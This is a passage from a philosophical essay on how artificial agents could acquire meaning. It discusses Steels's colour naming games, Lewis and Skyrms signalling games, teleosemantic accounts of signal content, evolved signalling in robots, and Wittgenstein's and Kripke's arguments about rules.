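5. The hearer finds the category to which it links the word most strongly and points to the chip that excites that category most.
6. If the hearer has never met the word, the round fails and the speaker points to the topic. The hearer finds or creates a category that singles out that chip and links the word to it at 0.5.
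7. Both agents adjust their links, and a category that helped in a successful round grows stronger.

Suppose the topic is a yellow chip, next to a red, a green and a blue one, and the game has been going for a while. The speaker has a category that covers only the yellow chip. We can call this its yellow category, though the agent has no such name for it. The speaker links the words "bolima" and "wabado" to this category, with scores of 0.6 and 0.4, so it says "bolima". The hearer links "bolima" most strongly to its own yellow category, finds that the yellow chip fits that category best, and points to it. These scores are made up, but they change according to Steels and Belpaeme's rule, which moves each link's score by 0.1.

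| Link | Before | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker: "bolima" and yellow | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Speaker: "bolima" and orange | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Speaker: "wabado" and yellow | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Hearer: "bolima" and yellow | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Hearer: "wabado" and yellow | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

After a success, the speaker weakens the word's links to its other categories, and the hearer weakens other words for the same category. Before this round, the hearer would have called the chip "wabado" had it been the speaker. Now it would say "bolima", so the two agents' use of words is more alike. If the hearer had pointed to the green chip, the speaker would have shown it the right one, and the hearer would have adjusted its yellow category as well as its score for the word.

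No agent can see another's scores, and there is no central list of words. But agents use a word more when it succeeds, which makes it succeed more often, until it replaces the competing words. Steels and Belpaeme compare this to ants, which lay scent on the way back from food and so draw more ants onto the same path.

### How well the agents did

In 2008 Steels reported that a population of 20 agents succeeded more often as they played more games, until they almost always succeeded. In the run that Steels and Belpaeme describe in most detail, 10 agents succeeded in about 90% of their guessing games. A hearer that picked one of the four chips at random would be right 25% of the time. The agents fell short of 100% because some chips lie on the border between two categories, and two agents may disagree about them, as people do about the colour of a shirt.

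Steels and Belpaeme also report a test that Joris Bleys ran after commentators complained that all the agents had identical colour vision. He compared populations of 20 agents with identical vision to populations of the same size in which vision varied at random from agent to agent. Success rose in much the same way in both, although the categories of different agents were about twice as far apart when their vision varied. Agents evidently don't need identical categories to understand one another well enough for the game.

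To test whether a vocabulary could outlast the agents that invented it, Steels and Belpaeme replaced one agent in a population of five with a newcomer every 1,000, 200 or 20 games. The newcomers started with no categories or words and failed at first, but they soon learned the words in use, and the population stayed successful unless agents were replaced too quickly. A group of robots would have to do the same on a larger scale to sustain its own standard after the engineers had gone.

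### What talking adds

In another experiment, 10 agents played only the first half of the game. Each agent had to find a category that separated the topic from three other chips, without communicating with the others. After 1,000 games they succeeded nearly every time, compared with about 26% of the time for agents with randomly created categories. So the agents could tell colours apart without words.

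But they did it in different ways. Steels and Belpaeme measured the distance between two agents' sets of categories, where 0 meant the sets were identical, and repeated each experiment with five separate populations.

| | Average difference within a population | Average difference between populations |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that only discriminated | 9.2 to 9.8 | 10.1 to 11.3 |
| Agents that also talked | 0.3 to 0.6 | 3.8 to 6.1 |

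The comparison along each row is informative, but comparing the rows with each other is risky because the measure goes down when agents have more categories. Agents that never talked differed from members of their own population nearly as much as from agents in other populations. Among agents that talked, those from different populations differed roughly ten times as much as those from the same population. All the agents had the same kind of colour vision and drew their chips from the same set, so the similarity within a population must have come from talking.

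Agents can also get this result without talking. When Steels and Belpaeme let the categories evolve, copying the agents that discriminated best and mutating the copies, each population ended up with nearly identical categories. The researchers recommend talking for robots because it is much faster. When they added new colours, learning agents adapted within a couple of dozen games, while evolving ones needed about 20 generations.

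So the experiment may explain how meanings come to be shared without explaining how they come to exist. Harnad (2005), in *Language and the game of life*, made a similar complaint about the colour experiments: "clearly one must have categories before one can share them". He thinks categories come from the consequences of getting things wrong. A forager that mistakes a poisonous mushroom for an edible one gets sick and learns from it. In the colour game, a wrong guess has no consequence until the programmer decides that guessing is what counts and feeds the result back as an error. Harnad also points out that telling a chip apart from three others in view is easier than recognising a kind of thing when it appears alone. He concludes that the simulations have the right components but combine them wrongly.

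Steels would probably reply that the silent agents are an artificial case. In their response to the commentators, he and Belpaeme say that in a more realistic setting an agent would play the discrimination game only as part of a larger task, such as the guessing game. They also say that success and failure in talking change an agent's categories, so the agents do more than label categories they already have. Where a talking agent draws the border between yellow and green depends partly on its exchanges with other agents. Steels's *The role of language in learning grounded representations* also argues that language is crucial to learning because it gives an agent feedback and narrows the representations it might form.

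This is a good answer to the charge of labelling, but it doesn't show that talking creates meaning. Steels and Belpaeme wonder whether choosing food could be the larger task instead, and an animal can choose food alone. On Steels's account, meaning comes from distinctions that matter in a task, and a solitary mushroom-eater would have those. Other agents make it possible for an agent to draw a distinction in the wrong place. A silent agent can fail to single out a chip, but if it succeeds, it doesn't matter whether its category's border is nearer to yellow or to green. An agent that talks will lose games if its border is far from everyone else's. A word such as "bolima" also has no use until at least two agents use it.

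In other settings, even the alignment may depend less on talking. Vera (2026), in *Lexical Consensus*, taught agents words for photographs of frogs, ships, trucks and so on. The words were Lewis Carroll's inventions, such as "slithy" and "vorpal", so they had no ready-made meaning. The agents perceived the photographs through a pretrained vision model that stayed fixed. Vera decided which word went with which kinds of picture and showed the agents examples. By Steels's criterion this is supervised learning, and the semantics came from the experimenter.

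The results still bear on Steels's claims. Agents easily learned a word for one kind of thing, or for two kinds that look alike, but they did little better than chance when a word covered two kinds that look very different. Vera then used 100 kinds of picture to separate the effect of looking alike from the effect of being related in meaning. Visual distance explained about a quarter of the variation in accuracy that relatedness left unexplained, while relatedness explained almost none of what visual distance left unexplained.

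In a further experiment, several agents learned from separate examples and then tried to agree on how to use the words. They converged, but a comparison with agents that got no feedback from one another showed that this was mostly because they shared a way of seeing. Agreeing on words refined how the agents used them but hardly changed their internal representations.

This doesn't refute Steels and Belpaeme. Vera's agents had fixed perception and words chosen for them, so consensus had little left to change, whereas Steels and Belpaeme chose colours with no natural clusters. When they used colours from photographs of landscapes or city streets and grouped them with a standard clustering method, the differences between agents fell by about half without any talking. So two robots may both use a good word for frogs simply because they see the same way. To show that conversation produced their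 agreement, an experimenter needs a comparison group that doesn't talk.

Vogt and Smith, who also commented on the colour paper, doubt that agents need to know whether they have been understood. They proposed that a hearer could work out a word's meaning by noticing what is present each time it hears the word. Steels and Belpaeme answer that this is too slow, and that when Steels tried it with real robots, their categories didn't become similar enough for successful communication. They add that their agents never correct each other's words. The agents get evidence that something went wrong in the same way as a mother who asks her child for a cookie and gets a doll.

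The Brussels group has also made these experiments easier to repeat. *A Practical Guide to Studying Emergent Communication through Grounded Language Games* describes a toolkit for running them on robots and uses a colour naming game as its example. The agents again start without concepts or words and perceive only average colour values.

### Whether this answers Searle or Harnad

Steels's experiments directly address Harnad's question about where a symbol's interpretation comes from. Nobody at the laboratory decided that "bolima" would mean yellow, and to find out what it means an experimenter has to look at how the agents use it. (Whether the designers supplied meaning in some less obvious way, through the choice of game or sensors, is a separate matter.)

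Searle's argument, however, applies wherever the rules come from. If he did one agent's work by hand, he would himself write "bolima" next to some numbers in a notebook and still have no idea that the numbers had anything to do with colours.

So Steels has answered the claim that a computer lacks meanings because humans programmed it, which is weaker than Searle's claim. One could still reply to Searle that the man's ignorance doesn't show that the whole system lacks understanding, but that reply would work equally well for Shakey and doesn't need robots that invent their own words.

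The experiments do deprive Searle of one explanation, though. He can say that Shakey's symbols seem to be about pyramids because Nilsson had pyramids in mind, but no programmer had yellow in mind for "bolima". He must hold either that the word isn't about anything, or that it is about yellow only because the experimenters watching the game interpret it that way. The second option is hard to reconcile with the fact that the hearer points to the yellow chip whether or not anyone is watching. Searle would presumably choose the first and treat "bolima" as a link in a causal chain.

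Steels also replies directly to Searle about what sort of explanation intentionality needs. He distinguishes material explanations from system explanations. We give a material explanation when we explain why oil floats on water by the properties of the two liquids. A system explanation of money cites agreements, central banks and trust, and the monetary system kept working when the euro replaced the franc, the lira and the Deutschmark. Steels thinks Searle demands a material explanation of intentionality, when the right one is a system explanation of how agents link sensations, categories and words and adjust those links together. He notes that even photosynthesis, one of Searle's own examples, can use many different materials.

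Searle, however, doesn't insist on neurons, and the example of money supports his view. A banknote is money because people who already have beliefs and purposes treat it as money. If words among robots were like banknotes, they would need users with minds. Photosynthesis is a better example, since a plant's chemistry doesn't depend on what anybody thinks of it. But photosynthesis produces sugar, and Searle can ask what the robots' adjustments produce besides better guesses.

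The researchers who ran a later naming game with physical robots think that the adjustments produce intentionality. Their robots built up the links they needed to name things and used them successfully. The researchers concluded that such dynamics can explain both symbol grounding and intentionality, and that brains and other physical systems can take part in them equally well. Naming is a harder test than it sounds. In *A boy named Sue*, Steels, Loetzsch and Spranger (2016) observe that it is still unclear to psychologists what criteria people use for names, and that children need years to learn these criteria.

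Searle could work through the main colour experiments by hand, since they were computer simulations based on a spectrometer's measurements of the chips, but not the naming game with physical robots. Even with physical robots, inferring intentionality from successful naming requires the further premise that taking part in this kind of process is what makes a state about something. Searle rejects that premise, and the robots' success can't establish it.

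The colour game doesn't meet Steels's own standard for solving the symbol grounding problem, which is that we must understand, at least in principle, how individuals choose the meanings they find worthwhile. His example is a drawing of a double-decker bus by Monica, a four-year-old girl. She put the conductor in the middle and drew him large, probably because buying a ticket was an important event for her. The speaker in the colour game picks its topic at random, and neither agent has any use for the chip that the hearer points to. If a robot needed the yellow chip, as the warehouse robots need their chargers, confusing yellow with green could leave it without the chip as well as losing it a tenth of a point.

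## The case from selection: how a signal comes to be about something

A robot that follows a charger signal and finds no charger has wasted time and battery power. Some philosophers base a theory of content on such successes and failures. On their view, a signal is about the condition that made responding to it successful in the past, and it is false when that condition is missing. This holds even if nobody interprets the signal. The theory relies on game theory to explain how agents with no common language could settle on signals.

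### Lewis's signalling game

The philosopher David Lewis described the game in *Convention* (1969). A sender sees the state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver who sees only the signal chooses an act. In the simplest case, both gain when the act fits the state.

Suppose the free charger in the warehouse is on the left half the time and on the right half the time. The robot with a camera can emit a tone or a click, and the robot without a camera can turn left or right. They carry crates together, so each scores 1 if the second robot reaches the charger and 0 if it doesn't.

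The sender has four possible rules for assigning signals to states, and the receiver has four for assigning acts to signals. Of the 16 combinations, twelve succeed half the time, two always fail, and two always succeed:

| | Charger on the left | Charger on the right |
|---|---|---|
| First convention | tone, turn left | click, turn right |
| Second convention | click, turn left | tone, turn right |

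Both of these are strict Nash equilibria, meaning that either robot would do worse if it alone changed its rule. Nothing about a tone makes it a natural signal for chargers on the left, so any meaning it has is conventional.

Lewis assumed that the players chose their rules rationally and that each knew the other did too. Such players already have beliefs, so they can't explain where beliefs come from. The philosopher Brian Skyrms replaced rational choice with natural selection or simple learning, neither of which requires beliefs.

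### How a convention arises without anyone intending it

One learning rule uses urns of coloured balls, as Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, describe. The sender has an urn for each state, with balls for "tone" and "click". The receiver has an urn for each signal, with balls for "left" and "right". Every urn starts with one ball of each kind. In each round:

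1. The sender draws a ball from the urn for the state it sees and sends that signal.
2. The receiver draws a ball from the urn for that signal and performs that act.
3. Both put their balls back and, if the act fitted the state, each adds another ball of the kind it drew.

At first the robots succeed half the time. Suppose that in the first round the charger is on the left, the sender draws "tone" and the receiver draws "left". When the charger is next on the left, their chance of success will be 61%. When it is on the right, their chance will be 42%, because the sender still emits a tone half the time and the receiver now tends to answer a tone by turning left. Their overall chance has risen only from 50% to 51.4%. But a choice that has succeeded becomes more likely, so it gets more opportunities to succeed again.

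Argiento, Pemantle, Skyrms and Volkov proved in 2009 that in this game the players eventually match signals to states one to one. Chance determines which of the two conventions they reach. As Hu and colleagues point out, the players need not know that they are coordinating or even that they are in a communication game. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* starts from the same two-state game, and its receiver also has to learn from rewards what signals mean.

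For a large population, theorists use an equation called the replicator dynamics. If *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is the share of the population that follows rule *i*, *W*<sub>*i*</sub> is that rule's average payoff and *W* is the average payoff of the whole population, then

d*x*<sub>*i*</sub>/d*t* = *x*<sub>*i*</sub>(*W*<sub>*i*</sub> − *W*)

A rule spreads when it does better than average and declines when it does worse. If slightly more senders use the tone for "left" than for "right", receivers that turn left at a tone do better and become more common, which helps those senders. *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* (Skyrms, 2008) reports that almost every starting mix leads to one of the two conventions when the states are equally likely. The equation for this process can also describe imitation of successful neighbours, and it is a limiting case of reinforcement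 learning.

### When no convention arises

This result is fragile. If the charger is on the right 90% of the time, a robot that always turns right succeeds 90% of the time without using the signals. The sender then gains nothing by varying its signals, and the receiver gains nothing by attending to signals that carry no information. Theorists call this a pooling equilibrium. Skyrms reports that some starting populations end up there, and that the share that do depends on how unequal the probabilities are.

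Perfect signaling may also fail to develop when there are three equally likely states. The sender may use two signals for the first state and one signal for both of the others, so the receiver has to guess between those two. The pair then succeeds two-thirds of the time, and neither can improve the result by changing alone. Hu and colleagues proved that urn learning can end in arrangements like this for any number of states and signals, with synonyms for some states and one signal covering several others. They remark that most common languages have such flaws.

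A lack of communication can be more stable when sending or listening lowers an agent's payoff. In one of Skyrms's examples, success adds 1 to the payoff, the rarer state occurs a third of the time, sending one of the signals subtracts 0.3, and listening subtracts 0.1. If the sender always uses the other signal, which subtracts nothing, and the receiver never listens, each does worse by changing alone. Random mutation can help agents start signalling because it keeps unused rules in the population, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. So agents that interact and share interests may never develop meaningful signals.

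### Measuring the information in a signal

Skyrms also proposed a measure of what a signal conveys, in his book *Signals* (2010). For each state, it takes the probability of the state once the signal has occurred, divides by the probability of the state beforehand, and takes the logarithm to base 2:

log<sub>2</sub>( P(state | signal) / P(state) )

The signal's informational content is the list of these numbers, one for each state. Zero means the signal leaves that state's probability unchanged, and +1 means the signal doubles it. If a signal rules out all but the second of four equally likely states, its content is ⟨−∞, 2, −∞, −∞⟩.

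Suppose the warehouse robots have settled on the first convention, but glare sometimes makes the camera misread the scene. The first robot emits the tone 90% of the time when the charger is on the left and 20% of the time when it is on the right, and otherwise clicks. The tone therefore sounds in 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 55% of all rounds. The charger is on the left in 0.45/0.55, or about 82%, of the rounds with a tone, compared with 50% of all rounds. The base-2 logarithm of 0.818/0.5 is about 0.71.

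| | Charger on the left | Charger on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before any signal | 50% | 50% |
| Probability after a tone | 82% | 18% |
| Information in the tone | +0.71 bits | −1.46 bits |
| Probability after a click | 11% | 89% |
| Information in the click | −2.17 bits | +0.83 bits |

These numbers depend on how often events occur, so they stay the same even if an onlooker reads the tone as a chess move. That answers part of Searle's objection that a signal has meaning only for an observer. But smoke also raises the probability of fire, so information of this kind is very common, and it cannot be false.

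Suppose the tone sounds and the charger is on the right. On this measure, the tone's content is that "left" has become more likely and "right" less likely. That is still correct, since the calculation already allows for the 18% of tones that sound when the charger is on the right. If the camera got worse, the numbers would change to match. Fred Dretske's earlier theory, from 1981, was stricter, since a signal could have a state as its content only if it raised that state's probability to 1. The state must then hold whenever the signal occurs, so this theory doesn't allow for error either.

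Skyrms counts a signal as misinformation when it raises the probability of a state that the world is not in. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, object that this also covers signals that are merely vague. Suppose a signal means "the charger is on the left or straight ahead" and the charger is on the left. The signal is true, but it has raised the probability that the charger is straight ahead. They also observe that informational content doesn't depend on whether the signal benefits anyone. It would be the same if the receiver always chose the worst possible act.

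### Error from past success

Ruth Millikan, David Papineau and, in his later work, Dretske developed teleosemantics, which uses the idea of a function to explain how a signal can be wrong. A heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts helped their owners survive by pumping it, which is why there are hearts now. A heart that fails to pump still has that function. Similarly, a signal can have the function of guiding a receiver under a certain condition even when that condition is absent.

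Vervet monkeys make a particular sound when they see a snake, and the monkeys that hear it run for cover. Shea and colleagues use this case to explain the theory. Responding to the call has helped when there was a snake, so the call means "Snake!" even if most calls are false alarms. On a purely informational theory, such a call would mean "probably no snake, but more likely than usual".

To apply the theory to the warehouse, we first ask why the second robot still turns left at a tone. It does so because turning left at a tone has usually led to a charger, and it led to one only when the charger was on the left. The tone therefore means "charger on the left". It is false when glare produces it while the charger is on the right. This happens in 20% of right-hand cases, which make up 10% of all rounds and 18% of all tones. An engineer who had written "tone = charger on the right" in the code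 comments would be wrong.

Shea and colleagues turn this into a measure they call functional content. It applies only to a system at an equilibrium that some selection process maintains, and only to a signal that the receiver treats differently from some other available signal. The calculation takes these steps:

1. Find the baseline, which is the average payoff of the best the receiver could do without signals. Here it is 0.5.
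2. For each state in which the sender uses the signal, subtract the baseline from the payoff, and keep the state only if sender and receiver both do better than the baseline.
3. Weight each gain by the probability of the state given the signal, and scale the results so that they add up to 1.

When a tone is followed by a left turn, the payoff is 1 if the charger is on the left, a gain of 0.5, and 0 if it is on the right. The functional content of the tone is therefore ⟨1, 0⟩, although the probabilities of left and right after a tone are ⟨0.82, 0.18⟩. The robots are at an equilibrium as long as the sender can't correct for the glare by changing its signalling rule. If a vervet call also gave some protection against wild dogs, its functional content would include dogs to a lesser degree.

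This measure can also identify deception. In one of their models, males signal their quality to females, and sending the signal reduces a low-quality male's payoff more than a high-quality male's. At one equilibrium, all high-quality males and a third of low-quality males send the signal, and females accept half of the males that send it. A male that sends it is equally likely to be of either kind, so the signal rules out neither. But its functional content is that the male is of high quality, because mating in response to the signal benefits both sides only when he is. The signal is false when a low-quality male sends it, and he deceives the female if she accepts.

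The same account also applies to states inside an agent. When the tone sounds, something changes in the second robot's controller, and that change turns the wheels. The controller has kept this arrangement because it has led to chargers on the left, so the internal state, like the tone, has the content "charger on the left" and can be wrong. This would meet the three conditions for rudimentary intentionality set out at the start: the state guides action, it can be wrong, and no human interpreter decides when it is wrong. However, Shea and colleagues don't claim that their measures capture the meaning of thoughts and sentences, and they allow that functional content may be only a precursor of real meaning.

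Searle rejects the starting point, arguing in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995) that functions are relative to observers. On his view, hearts cause blood to move, and we call this their function because we value survival. If we valued thumping noises above all else, we would say the heart was for thumping. A defender of teleosemantics can reply, without using the word "function", that hearts exist because earlier hearts pumped blood and not because they thumped, and that this causal fact holds whatever anyone values. Searle could accept this and still deny that a false tone is *mistaken* in the way a false belief is. This seems to be the main point of disagreement, because the history explains why the receiver turns left, but whether that explanation also supplies a standard the robot has failed to meet is a further question.

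### Whether training counts as selection

Most artificial agents acquire their behaviour through a training algorithm, not breeding. Shea and colleagues count learning as well as evolution, because in both the consequences of a behaviour affect whether it continues. Learning within a single individual is also central to Dretske's theory. On his account, it can give an internal state control over a movement because of what the state indicates, and the state then has the function of indicating that.

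Reinforcement learning fits this account well. The agent tries an action, and the algorithm makes that action more likely if it earned a good reward, much like adding a ball to an urn. The absence of a population and of reproduction seems unimportant if the agent's present behaviour exists because similar behaviour succeeded earlier. Supervised training is a harder case, because the explanation of why the network now outputs "left" involves somebody's labels and may not involve a charger at all.

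It also matters whether learning continues. Suppose someone rewires the camera after training so that the tone now goes with chargers on the right. If both robots have stopped learning, the second robot keeps turning left, and on the historical view nearly every tone is false. If they are still learning, turning left no longer gets the second robot to a charger, and the tone gradually comes to mean "charger on the right". Only robots that keep learning, or keep evolving, can sustain a standard of their own in the sense of correcting departures from it.

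People usually choose the score that training maximises, which raises the separate question of whether the agents' meanings are really the designers'. Selection doesn't need such a score, though. *On The Evolutionary Origin of Symbolic Communication* describes a simulation in which no formula rated the agents' performance. Agents reproduced when they came close to one another, and with each birth another agent, chosen at random, died.

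### Robots that evolved signals

Neither a signal nor a response to it is much use without the other. As *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics* points out, each may be neutral or harmful when it first appears, so selection can easily remove it before the other evolves. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) tested when robots evolve communication despite this difficulty.

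Ten robots at a time moved around a three-metre by three-metre arena with a "food" source and a "poison" source. Both gave off red light. A robot could tell them apart only when it was very close, by sensing whether the circle of paper on the floor was grey or black. Every twentieth of a second, it gained a point if it was at the food and lost a point if it was at the poison. Each robot could also light up a blue ring, which the others could see. No more than eight robots could feed at once, so a robot that attracted others to the food might be pushed off it.

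A small neural network with ten inputs, three outputs and 30 connections controlled each robot. The connection strengths started at random, so the first robots had no built-in method for finding food and no built-in use for blue light. The researchers varied whether the ten robots in a colony were genetically identical or unrelated. They also varied whether they bred from the best individual robots or the best colonies. They ran each treatment 20 times, for 500 generations of 100 colonies.

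When the robots were identical and whole colonies were selected, two conventions evolved. In 12 of the 20 repetitions, the robots lit up near the food, and blue light attracted them. In the other eight, they lit up near the poison, and in seven of those, blue light repelled them. The food convention was more efficient, with an average score of about 260 compared with 197, but no population switched conventions in the last 200 generations. Robots that changed only how they signalled, or only how they responded, would have disrupted the convention. As in Lewis's game, the same signal came to go with opposite things in different populations, and an established convention persisted even when the other was better.

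Being able to signal also improved foraging for identical robots under individual selection and for unrelated robots under colony selection. It reduced foraging success for unrelated robots under individual selection. Those robots tended to light up far from the food, yet blue light attracted the others in 17 of the 20 repetitions. Floreano and colleagues call this deceptive. Their explanation is that early robots lit up at random, and because robots gathered at the food, there was more blue light there. On this account, robots evolved to follow blue light, and others then evolved to draw them away from the food by lighting up elsewhere.

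Mitri, Floreano and Keller examined this treatment more closely in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (2009). When they forced the robots to light up at random half the time, blue light was brighter near the food from the third generation on, and it attracted robots after the ninth. The light therefore carried information about food, although no robot had evolved to inform others. When the researchers let the robots' use of the light evolve, the information in the light peaked in generation 16 and then fell sharply, because the robots stopped lighting up near the food.

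The light never stopped carrying information about the food, because robots responded to it less as it became less informative. A robot that lit up near the food then lost less by doing so, which weakened the selection pressure to hide the food. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of the robots never lit up near the food, while 11.2% did so more than half the time they were there.

It is less clear whether the misleading robots sent false signals. By Shea and colleagues' definition, a signal has functional content only if there is some state in which both sides gain from its use. When a robot far from the food attracts others with its light, it gains and they lose. When it is at the food, it loses and they gain. There may therefore be no state in which both gain. The system may not have been at an equilibrium either, since the attraction to blue light was still declining. But receivers evolved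 to follow blue light because it led to food, so light that leads away from food is false for them. Shea and colleagues allow for separate contents for sender and receiver when their interests diverge, and that seems the better description here. Since deceptive behaviour can evolve in agents this simple, *After 150 years of watching* suggests comparing how complex and flexible deception is, and not merely whether it occurs.

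### A code that changed while the colony kept using it

Human languages change without breaking down, and a group of artificial agents that sustained its own meanings might have to do the same. *The rise and evolution of a referential code* (Chrupała, 2026) simulates such a change with agents modelled on honeybees. A bee that has found food performs a waggle dance, whose direction guides other bees. Species that build horizontal combs dance straight towards the food. Bees on a vertical comb cannot do this, so they use the angle between the dance and the vertical to show the angle between the food and the sun.

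Chrupała's population had 60 colonies of 80 workers, and colonies that foraged better had more offspring. In the first experiment, all combs were horizontal, and the colonies began with vague dances that few workers followed. Over 60 generations, precise dances evolved when food was moderately hard to find. They did not evolve when food was so scarce that workers rarely had anything to dance about, or so plentiful that searching at random worked just as well. To check that the dances were useful as well as precise, Chrupała compared workers that followed a dance with workers from the same colony that searched at random at the same time.

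The second experiment rewarded colonies for making their combs more vertical, which gradually made direct pointing unreliable. Chrupała counted a run as successful if the comb ended up mostly vertical and both dancers and followers gave the gravity code at least half the weight. In the most favourable settings, 95 of 100 runs succeeded when followers read dances on a tilted comb in a simple, slightly biased way, and 90 of 100 succeeded when they corrected for the tilt. Foraging did not collapse in any of these runs.

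Throughout the change, responding to a dance was useful because there was food in a certain direction. So on the selection view, the dances were always about the direction of food, although the way they showed it changed completely.

Evolution had less to produce in these agents than in Floreano's robots. Chrupała wrote both codes into the program, and evolution adjusted at most eight inherited traits, including how precisely the agents danced, how much weight they gave each code and how steeply the comb tilted. A computer search also found the favourable settings, which combined a high mutation rate with a large reward for vertical combs. Chrupała therefore claims to have shown only that such a change is possible, not how likely it was among real bees.

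### Swampman

If content depends on history, a thing without a history has no content. Donald Davidson imagined such a thing in *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987). Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house and seems to recognise his friends. According to teleosemantics, Swampman has no beliefs about the house or the friends, because neither selection nor learning has shaped him.

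Many people find it hard to accept that Swampman has no beliefs, since his brain is identical to Davidson's and he would do all the same things. If he sees a falling branch and jumps aside, it is natural to say he believed it would hit him. The objection also shows that, on the selection view, content adds nothing to what a creature can do at the moment, since two identical creatures can differ in content.

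Davidson himself denied that Swampman has thoughts, because Swampman has never met the friends he seems to recognise. Millikan also accepts that he has none. Her theory is about what beliefs are in the real world, and she doesn't think our reactions to an impossible coincidence can refute it, any more than a story about a watery liquid with a different chemistry could refute the discovery that water is H<sub>2</sub>O. Swampman would also start learning at once, so some of his states would soon have content, though nobody can say exactly when.

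Searle must disagree with them. He holds that anything with the causal powers of a brain has a mind, and Swampman has those powers from his first second. For Searle, a history of selection is therefore not necessary for intentionality. It isn't sufficient either, since a robot could have a long history of selection and still lack the right powers. The Swampman example can't settle who is right, because each side's verdict on it follows from its own theory.

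For robots, the coincidence is easier to state exactly. The genome of one of Floreano's robots had 240 bits, so the chance of getting a particular evolved genome by tossing coins is about 1 in 10<sup>72</sup>. A robot produced this way would light up at the food like its evolved twin, but on the selection view its light would at first mean nothing. A robot given a copy of an evolved genome is different, because the copy exists as a result of earlier robots' success with that genome. Floreano and colleagues' real robots were an intermediate case. Their genomes evolved over 500 generations in a physics simulation before being put into real robots, which behaved in the same way. These robots had a history of success, but only with simulated food. Anyone who thinks that a simulated charger cannot give a signal content must say that the real robots' lights had none either, at least until the robots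 had interacted with real lamps and paper.

### What exactly was selected for

A frog snaps its tongue at small dark things that move past it. In its ancestors' ponds, these were usually flies, and flies were food. The state that triggers the snap might therefore be about flies, food or small dark moving things. Jerry Fodor argued that selection cannot determine which, because in that environment a frog that caught one also caught the others. The answer affects what counts as a mistake. A frog that snaps at a lead pellet is mistaken if the content is "fly" but not if it is "small dark moving thing".

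The evolved robots raise the same problem. The researchers call the lamp "food", but a robot scored points only when its floor sensors detected the grey paper underneath. The robot's blue light might mean "food here", "grey paper here" or "points here".

Elliott Sober's distinction between selection *of* and selection *for* offers a partial answer. He describes a toy that sorts balls by letting small ones fall through holes. If all the small balls happen to be green, the toy selects green balls, but it selects them for being small, because their size lets them through. In the arena, the score depended on the paper, so selection favoured robots for reaching grey paper and not for reaching a red lamp. An experimenter could confirm this by moving the paper away from the lamp and checking which one earned points.

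In the warehouse, a charger on the left and a successful left turn always occur together, so this doesn't settle whether the tone is a report, "the charger is on the left", or a command, "turn left". Millikan answers that very simple signals report and command at once, and that the difference appears only in more complicated systems, where a receiver can use the same information for several purposes. That is plausible for a signal with exactly one response, and it means the tone lacks the separation between belief and desire that people have.

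A modeller also decides what counts as a state. A signal that covers both "left" and "straight ahead" is vague if they are two states but precise if they are one. Shea and colleagues face this problem when sender and receiver benefit in different states, and they have found no principled rule for when to merge states. Searle could say that the signal's content again depends on an observer. But describing the warehouse more coarsely or finely doesn't change where the robot must be for current to flow.

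The indeterminacy matters less when the rival contents would be wrong on the same occasions. This is true of "charger on the left", "current available on the left" and "turn left", so the tone can be wrong even if nothing decides between the three. A more serious rival is "the camera is showing pattern P", where P is whatever image triggers the tone, because the tone would then be true even when glare produced P. Millikan rules out this kind of content by starting from the receiver. An image in the first robot's camera has never helped the second robot charge its battery when there was no charger.

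## The case from shared standards of correctness

On the selection view, a history of success explains why the second warehouse robot turns left at a tone. But no robot in that history holds another to a standard, and some philosophers think a signal has no right or wrong use unless somebody holds its users to one. On their view, original intentionality belongs first to a community whose members treat one another's moves as correct or incorrect, and individuals have it by taking part. Interaction would then be necessary for there to be any contents at all, whereas in Steels's colour game it may only have aligned contents the agents already had.

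### Wittgenstein on rules and private language

The view owes most to Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). In one example, a teacher trains a pupil to add 2, using numbers up to 1,000. Beyond 1,000 the pupil writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012, and insists that he is going on in the same way. His training exercises also fit the rule "add 2 up to 1,000, then add 4". The teacher could offer a second rule for interpreting the first, but the pupil could misapply that one too. Wittgenstein concluded that following a rule can't always consist in interpreting it. Following a rule is a practice, and someone can think he is following a rule when he isn't.

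The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* describes a private language as one whose words refer to sensations that only the speaker can know, so that nobody else can understand it. A diary in a personal code doesn't qualify, because someone could in principle decipher it. Wittgenstein imagines a man who writes "S" in his diary whenever he has a certain sensation. If the man wonders whether today's sensation is the same as last week's, he has only his own impression to go on. Whatever seems right to him will be right, so he has no standard to meet. However baffling people find the robots' tone, it is not private in this sense, because the other robots can respond to it and find the charger.

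Saul Kripke drew a stronger conclusion in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose someone has never added numbers as large as 57. Nothing in her past sums shows that by "plus" she meant addition and not "quus", which gives the same results for smaller numbers but makes 68 quus 57 equal 5. Kripke argued that no fact about her alone could determine which she meant. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* illustrates his solution with colour words. We judge that someone means green by "green" when her use of the word agrees with ours. Attributing meaning therefore requires a community whose members respond alike.

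Wittgenstein's readers have long disputed whether he thought language had to be social in fact or only capable of being shared. Kloeg (2013), in *Community Rules*, argues that one can keep the insights of the private language argument and still allow a lone individual to follow rules. That seems right, at least about the diary. The diarist lacks any check on his impression, and other people are only one kind of check. A solitary robot that marks a charger on its map and later fails to draw current there has another kind. So the private language argument does not by itself establish that agents need one another.

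### Haugeland's conformists and Brandom's scorekeepers

In "The Intentionality All-Stars" (1990), John Haugeland sorted theories of original intentionality by whether they look for it first in inner states, in a creature's dealings with its surroundings, or in social practice. To explain the social kind, he imagined creatures that tend to copy one another and to discourage any neighbour that does things differently. Their behaviour comes to fall into distinct types. A departure from a type is then more than unusual, because the other creatures treat it as wrong.

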